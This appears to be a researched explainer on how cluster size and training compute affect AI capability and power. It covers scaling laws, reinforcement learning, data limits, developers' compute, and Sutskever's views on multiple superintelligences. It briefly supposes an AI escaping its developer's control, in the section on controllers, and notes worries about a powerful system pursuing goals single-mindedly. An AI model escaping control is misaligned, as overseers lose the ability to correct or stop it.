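# Cluster size, computing power and the power of AI systems: how much scale buys, how large clusters can get, and whether one system or several will hold the lead

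## What does it mean to say that an AI's power depends on the size of its cluster?

Large AI models run on clusters, which are groups of specialized chips wired together to work on one job. Developers use clusters to train a model, to run it for users after training, and to try out ideas for the next one. "Compute" means both this computing work and the hardware that does it. Since 2020, developers of the largest language models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. Such rapid growth raises the questions of how far an AI's power depends on hardware and whether the owner of the biggest cluster will end up with the most powerful AI.

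In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence, how much room there is "at the top", above human ability. Patel wanted to know whether a superintelligence would be godlike next to the rest of civilization or would feel like one more agent or group of agents. Sutskever said that intuitions differ. He was sure that such an AI would be very powerful, and he thought that several would most likely appear at roughly the same time. He added that if the cluster is "literally continent-sized", the result could be really powerful, and that he would like to see some restraint on such systems or some kind of agreement. Earlier, he had said it would help if someone could cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he was not sure how. He worried that a strong enough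 system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results.

He gave no calculation for any of this, and hardware was not his main theme. Elsewhere in the interview he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He had in mind an AI that would learn a new job as well as a person does, which he put 5 to 20 years away. So he was claiming only that a gigantic cluster would make an AI very powerful if the AI had a good enough way of learning.

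Sutskever's case for several AIs at once rests mostly on precedent. When one company makes an advance, the others rush to match it, and after a while they have something similar and prices fall. He also expected companies to specialize, because each would put so much compute and experience into one field that rivals would not want to repeat the effort. Patel objected that the first company with a human-like learner could set one copy to learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called that a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go otherwise. The precedent supports his view, but it comes from a period when being ahead did not by itself make a company's models learn faster, whereas in the case Patel described it would.

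### Spanning a continent or covering one

"Continent-sized" can describe two very different machines. One is a continent-spanning cluster, made up of separate data centers thousands of kilometers apart that work on one job. Distance alone does not make such a cluster powerful. Two modest data centers in Oregon and Virginia that shared a training run would span North America but could hold fewer chips than one large campus in Texas.

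A continent-covering cluster is a hypothetical machine whose chips and power supply would fill a large share of a continent's land. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. North America is about seven million times that size.

The obstacles also differ. Spanning is a networking problem, and companies already have a reason to work on it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) expects that power shortages at single sites may push developers to distribute training over several. Covering would take energy, money and materials on a scale that no industry has approached.

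Sutskever's "literally" suggests that he meant a cluster covering a whole continent. *Information Overload* (Witt, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly guessing that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers". But Earth has only seven continents, which leaves little room for several clusters of that size at the same time. Everything Sutskever said fits a looser reading, that he meant a cluster vastly larger than any in existence.

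### Chips, sites and units

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of parallel calculations that AI models need. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

A cluster differs from a data center because it is defined by its network connections rather than its location. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), whether or not a network joins them. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled data on about 500 "AI supercomputers", require each one to be on a single contiguous campus and able to support the training of large models. A cluster spread over two states would count as two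 machines under their definition.

In training, developers feed a model data and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe training runs that use tens of thousands of chips and work best when the chips exchange data over very fast connections. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Copies of a model can serve different users without exchanging data, so inference is far easier than training to spread over many sites.

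The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model's weights. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, and depends on how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so a figure given without its number format can mislead by a factor of two. For example, Epoch AI compares an 8-bit speed of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for Abilene with a 16-bit speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the cluster that trained GPT-4, and gets a ratio of more than 250. With 16-bit speeds for both, the ratio is about 130.

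To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its peak speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit format. (Nvidia also lists a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

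### From megawatts to a training run

Companies often keep their chip counts secret, but a site's cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites, and companies have to file permits for backup generators. Researchers therefore often estimate a site's electricity use first and then work out how many chips it could run. For this they need the site's IT power, which is the power that the computing hardware alone draws. Cooling, lighting and losses add another 20 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI. This is why Abilene, with an IT power of 824 megawatts (MW), also appears in plans as a 1.2-gigawatt site.

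Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formulas for converting IT power to peak speed. The conversion below applies them to Abilene and adds a last step, which assumes that the chips sustain 30 percent of their peak speed and that the training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

| Quantity | How to get it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | Epoch AI's estimate for the site | 824 MW |
| Number of chips | 824 MW ÷ (1,000 W per chip × 1.74) | about 470,000 |
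| H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate for the site | 1.02 million |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1.02 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Training compute | peak speed × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds | about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The factor 1.74 covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking gear that AI chips need. The chip count is rough because 1,000 watts is a round number. The count implies that each chip at Abilene is equivalent to a little over two H100s, which is plausible for the generation after the H100.

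Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100e, which provides a check on the last step. For that many H100e, the same two assumptions give 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement supports only the product of the two assumptions, since 60 percent of peak for 50 days would give the same total. Abilene could thus do about ten times the work of the Grok 4 run in 100 days, if its user gave the whole site to one job. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the Grok 4 run. Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger than Abilene. Epoch AI puts it at 1.1 million H100e in its list of data centers and at 1.5 million in its trends overview.

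H100e measures peak arithmetic, but real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. This matters most for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e would not have shown this difference.

### Capability and power

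Capability here means what one copy of a model can do, such as find a certain bug or prove a certain theorem. Power means what the whole system can bring about, with all its copies and the tools, money and access they have. Suppose a developer has a model that works as well as one good engineer. Running ten million copies instead of ten would not change the model's capability, but the system could then staff an industry.

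More compute could increase an AI's power in three ways. The developer can use it to train a better model, to run more or faster copies of the existing model, or to run experiments that find better methods sooner and so speed up research on the next model. Capability and power are a little harder to separate in the second case, because a model with more time to think about a problem can often solve a harder one.

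Research, training and inference all draw on the same stock of chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* splits the compute of leading developers among them. The split can matter as much as the total. Sutskever used this point to defend his own company, which had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals. He said that much of the rivals' compute goes to inference and part of their research goes into product features, so the gap in what remains for research is a lot smaller than it looks. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that a big company spreads such a sum over many projects. He conceded that much more compute helps in building the very best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods.

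Patel sketched a case in which extra copies of a model add a great deal. Each copy learns a different job in the economy, and the developer merges what they have learned into a single model, which people cannot do with their minds. That model could do every job, and would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own code. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible after such a broad deployment, but would not say how rapid, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. Asked later about the gains from copying himself, he expected diminishing returns, since a research team benefits from people who think differently. The two views are compatible because copies in different jobs collect different knowledge, while identical copies working on one research problem will tend to have the same ideas.

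### How many systems, and how many controllers

Sutskever forecasts several AIs without specifying what counts as one. A million running copies of one model are a single AI if we count sets of weights, and a million AIs if we count copies. The useful unit for the question of dominance is a group of copies that act together toward the same ends. Such a group need not correspond to a single cluster, since two groups can share a data center and one group can run across twenty.

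The number of controllers, meaning the people or organizations that decide what the systems do, can differ from the number of AI systems. One company could own five AIs, and a government could direct the AIs of five companies. Thousands of organizations can run the same model on their own hardware once its developer has published the weights. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would have no human controller. The distinction matters for capping cluster size, because a limit on each cluster would still leave one owner free to run many of them.

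The company that owns a cluster may not control the AI that runs on it. Amazon owns the large site at New Carlisle, Indiana, but the AI company Anthropic uses it. Oracle owns the site at Abilene, and OpenAI uses it. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a given site, or how much of it they use, because the rental deals are secret. A map of the world's largest clusters therefore does not reliably show who controls the most compute.

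Sutskever's hopes depend partly on the AI systems themselves and partly on who controls them. He thought things could go well for quite some time if the first several "dramatic" systems care about sentient life. For the longer run, he considered a world in which every person has an AI that does their bidding, which would mean about as many controllers as people. He found this precarious because the AI would earn the money, argue its owner's case in politics and write a short report, which the owner would approve without taking part any more.

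## How much more capable does a model become when it is trained on more compute?

The best understood stage of building a large language model is pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how poorly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 15 percent has a loss of about 1.9.

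Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, better chips and longer training runs. Training costs have grown by 3.5 times a year. Developers have been willing to pay partly because researchers found they could use small, cheap models to predict how far the loss will fall in a large one.

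### The scaling law

The formulas behind these predictions are called scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They found that each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, and saw no sign of this trend changing at the largest scales they tested. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

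Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice after training more than 400 models. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, giving the smaller models more text. The best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate as compute increased. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as the older Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and beat it on a large range of tasks.

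Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to training schedules. The adjustments to a model's weights get smaller toward the end of a training run. Kaplan and colleagues judged training on less text by runs that had not yet reached this phase, which made it look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

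- L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs.

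To find the best split between size and data, we need to know how much compute training takes. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much, or 4N FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, so the total for D tokens is C ≈ 6ND.

With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so a larger model has to make do with less text. Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

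αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, making the model 1 percent larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1 percent more text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are close to one half, and a hundred times more compute is best used to train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text. The avoidable part of the loss, L − E, shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

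However, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Those constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the paper's other two methods also supported 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. With the corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20. The original team confirmed that the error occurred because its fitting program had stopped too early.

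Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained on more data takes less compute to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### A hundred times Grok 4

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes C/6 equal to 8.3 × 10²⁵, and G is 0.12. With that much compute, the loss is lowest for a model with about 2.3 trillion parameters trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The model's limited size adds 0.024 to the unavoidable loss of 1.817, and the limited data adds 0.023. The table shows the same calculation for larger budgets.

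| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 1.8643 | |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 trillion | 110 trillion | 1.8484 | 0.016 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 25 trillion | 340 trillion | 1.8379 | 0.011 |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 80 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1.8309 | 0.007 |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 260 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 1.8263 | 0.005 |
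| 5 × 10³¹ | 850 trillion | 9,800 trillion | 1.8232 | 0.003 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. A hundredfold increase over Grok 4's compute lowers the loss by 0.026, or 1.4 percent. A further thousandfold increase lowers it by only 0.015.

These figures show the shape of the curve much better than they forecast any real model. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the runs behind the fit had at most 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, so even the first row of the table assumes more than a hundred times as many of each. With the original constants, the same hundredfold step would lower the loss by 0.040. xAI also used a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4, in addition to pre-training. Epoch AI warns that its estimate for Grok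 4 depends largely on vague public statements by xAI.

The formula itself may also need changing. It treats the effects of size and data as independent of each other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134, and found that raising both together helps more than the formula implies. They added one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

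For runs well beyond the data in their own set, the average prediction error fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the other set it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. An error of 5 percent is large here, because 5 percent of 1.86 is about twice all the avoidable loss left at Grok 4's scale. With or without k in the formula, each tenfold step removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss, so returns diminish whichever version is right.

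### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall in loss as small as 1.4 percent can come with a clear improvement in ability. The corrected formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Before rounding, the difference is 0.026, which matches the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute over Grok 4. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. The same fall in loss might bring a different improvement at a higher level of ability.

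One reason is that the loss is an average per token, and small improvements compound over a long text. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a fall of ΔL multiplies the probability the model assigns to a text of n tokens by e^(nΔL). With a fall of 0.026 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the factor is nearly 200 billion. Reproducing an exact text is not the goal, but small improvements compound in a similar way over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps will finish 37 percent of such tasks, while one that makes a mistake on 0.5 percent will finish 61 percent.

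The average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Most tokens in a text are easy to guess or a matter of style. The few that decide whether a proof is valid or a program runs hardly affect the average, so a model can get much better at predicting them while its loss barely changes. As a result, nobody can tell from a predicted loss which tasks a future model will be able to do.

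### What benchmarks can tell us about compute

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126. Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with perhaps 12 to 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, scored 147. The evaluation group METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Training compute has been doubling about every five months, so a naive comparison of the two trends would suggest that a model trained with a hundred times as much compute can complete tasks about thirty times as long.

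But methods and data improved over the same years, so attributing the whole trend to compute overstates its effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142, only five points below Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that its training used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is in the same range as GPT-4's. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and Grok 4 therefore did not require Grok 4's compute. GPT-5 is an even clearer case, because it scored 150 to GPT-4.5's 138 while using less training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. (OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, counting the experiments that led up to the final run.) *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) similarly found that scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but that newer models beat older ones that had used the same amount.

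A fairer test compares models of different sizes that one developer trained at the same time, with the same methods and on roughly the same text. Meta's Llama models meet these conditions, and their index scores are as follows.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of compute | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters: 98 | 70 billion: 114 | 10 | about 15 |
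| Llama 3 | 8 billion: 116 | 70 billion: 123 | 9 | about 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion: 125 | 405 billion: 129 | 6 | about 5 |

Models trained on more compute scored higher every time. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute seems to shrink as models improve, but the scores' margins of error, several points either way, are too wide to be sure. The comparison also understates what compute can do, because the larger models were trained on no more text than the smaller ones.

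### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text as people wrote it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. RL began as a small addition to pre-training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 3.75 percent as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on the pre-training before it. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from its o1 model to the next, o3.

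Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours working out whether RL has scaling laws of its own. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At regular intervals they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

Here R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half closely followed the prediction.

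For the paper's best recipe, s was about 2 in shorter runs. At that value, the model makes 1 percent of its total gain by a tenth of C_mid and 99 percent by ten times C_mid. Compute beyond that point adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else. Pre-training has diminishing returns too, but RL with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems levels off much sooner.

Developers can raise the ceiling, though. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers for the calculations in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth as much RL compute. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose a recipe using little compute could pick the wrong one for a large cluster.

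If a larger model gains more from RL, pre-training still matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because they could control everything the model learned from. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. The loss after pre-training predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Within the range they studied, where scores had not reached a ceiling, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed number of points to a model's puzzle score, and the gain was larger for models that had seen more games. The best share of compute to use for RL rose with total compute, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters. In a smaller experiment with a language model trained on mathematical text, longer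 pre-training also made RL more productive.

Gains from RL in one subject may not carry over to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. The researchers also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted how many problems they solved at least once. In mathematics this number often fell after RL, even though the models did better on a single attempt. RL had reduced the average number of strategies the Qwen model used per problem from 3.2 to 2.7. On one planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, however, RL raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts.

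Cheng and colleagues also tried to predict performance later in training from earlier results, and the accuracy of their predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. So the reliable curve that Khatri and colleagues found applies to problems like those the model practices on. It is much less useful for predicting how RL will affect performance on other kinds of work.

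### Running out of text and time

The 36 trillion tokens in the first row of the loss table are already more than twice the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. A hundredfold increase in compute requires 340 trillion. If a developer has only 36 trillion and uses all the extra compute for a larger model, loss falls by 0.019 instead of 0.026, according to the formula. Even an infinitely large model would reduce loss by no more than 0.024, because the loss from limited data would remain.

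This is probably too optimistic. The developer's model would be trained on only 0.16 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because the formula fit them poorly. Some of those models had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models trained with similar compute.

Developers can stretch their text by training on it several times, paraphrasing it or having models write more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accounts for this in the scaling law by replacing D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or generated tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of such a token relative to a fresh one. The value of η depends on how heavily the developer uses the method. A model trained on a fixed collection of text has a minimum loss that no amount of compute can reduce. *Prescriptive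 Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends that developers who are short of text spend extra compute on larger models rather than more repetition. An influential 2023 analysis recommended the reverse, but its formula also favors larger models when its constants are fitted to the analysis's own data.

RL eases the shortage, since a model can make many attempts at one problem and learn from each batch. But RL needs problems whose answers a program can check, and these are easier to find in mathematics and programming than in law or management.

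The useful length of a training run is also limited. Frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would achieve more by starting later with better chips and methods. If the release date is fixed, a run of T years has to start T years earlier, with the chips and methods available then. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods 3-fold, the combined improvement is about 4.05-fold a year. The useful work done in the run is then proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

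On current trends, the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a hundredfold increase would take about three years and seven months. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster or by using several clusters for one run.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

In the first half of the interview, which Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. From about 2020 to 2025, they had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more compute and data. Companies loved it because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can promise that research will produce anything. But text is finite, so Sutskever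 argued that the recipe has to change and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever agreed that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. His deeper reason was that models generalize far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while another practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies design reinforcement learning problems with benchmarks in mind. That would explain why models did so well on hard tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, could introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

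The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models use reinforcement learning (RL) to learn to work through a problem at length. Models without such training had advanced by 6 points a year. Training compute did not start growing more than twice as fast, so the new training method probably accounts for much of the difference. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which raises their scores further.

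Progress on the index did not slow between the interview and mid-2026, though. The best score rose from 153 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, to 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is faster than 14 points a year. The current approach may still run out, as Sutskever expected.

His point about tests and real work has held up better. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index. It reported in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks came from one small organization, however, and a model below that standard could be anywhere from useless to nearly good enough.

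No developer has announced a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's, so nobody has directly tested the claim about a hundredfold increase. The Llama comparisons suggest that such an increase would add 9 to 30 points on the index if methods stayed the same, and the lower end looks more likely because the newer families gained less. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier. A gain of that size would be a large improvement but not obviously a transformation, which is roughly what Sutskever said. Equal gains in points can, however, differ in practical value. A ten-point gain that takes a model from just below to just above the level of a competent employee could change the economy far more than the previous ten-point gain.

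A direct test may be possible soon. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. At 30 percent of peak speed, the site could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about nine months.

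## Does the developer with the most compute build the best model?

The Llama models got better with more compute when Meta changed little else. But rival developers differ in methods, data and staff as well as compute, so the one with the most chips may not have the best model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

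| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals overlap so much that only SpaceXAI's place is fairly secure. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bills was close, at 1.64 million. Anthropic had not published its capacity, so the estimate for Anthropic starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to it in a memo to investors. The two companies' cloud bills for 2025 suggest a wider gap, $6.8 billion for Anthropic against $16.3 billion for OpenAI, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added much of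 its capacity late in the year. DeepMind's interval is wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses.

The later figures are mostly in dollars. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's was growing about threefold. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be nearly 60 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI.

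### Five developers and their models

Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that an OpenAI memo had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". In it, OpenAI said Anthropic was on "a meaningfully smaller curve" and expected it to have 3 to 4 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's capability index in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it in June 2026. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models.

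The developer with the most compute has not always had the best model. The top two models in November 2026 came from two of the three largest users of compute, but this would happen three times in ten even if compute made no difference. The 2026 models also depended partly on chips that their developers added after December 2025.

Differences in compute this small could easily fail to show up in a ranking, even if compute matters a great deal. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. The Llama models gained 5 to 15 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a 2.8-fold advantage in training compute would add about 2 to 7 points. The best score on the index rises by 14 points a year, so the developer with less compute could make up the difference by releasing its model two to six months later.

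The totals also include compute used for inference. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put at least two-thirds of its compute spending into training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had already been doing so in December, it would have had about 0.79 million H100e for R&D, against OpenAI's 0.87 million. OpenAI's lead would be 10 percent in R&D compute, compared with 46 percent in total compute. Sutskever also pointed out that the compute totals of his own company's rivals include inference.

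Good models also earn money that developers can spend on more compute. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it has been securing more capacity to meet demand. So even if ranking developers by compute and by model quality gave the same order, that would not prove that compute had produced the better models.

### Splitting performance into compute and technique

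A comparison across hundreds of models, some trained with thousands of times more compute than others, can say more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and fitted this formula:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + (period) + (developer) + ε

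Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remaining term, ε, captures what is specific to the individual model. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

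Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 47 percent remained unexplained. The team then broke down the improvement in the best model over time, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also broke down the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15 percent, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model (score rose from 30 to 85 percent) | Smallest model above 15 percent (compute fell 50-fold) |
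|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Below the frontier, better technique made up for a large cut in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without superior access to compute.

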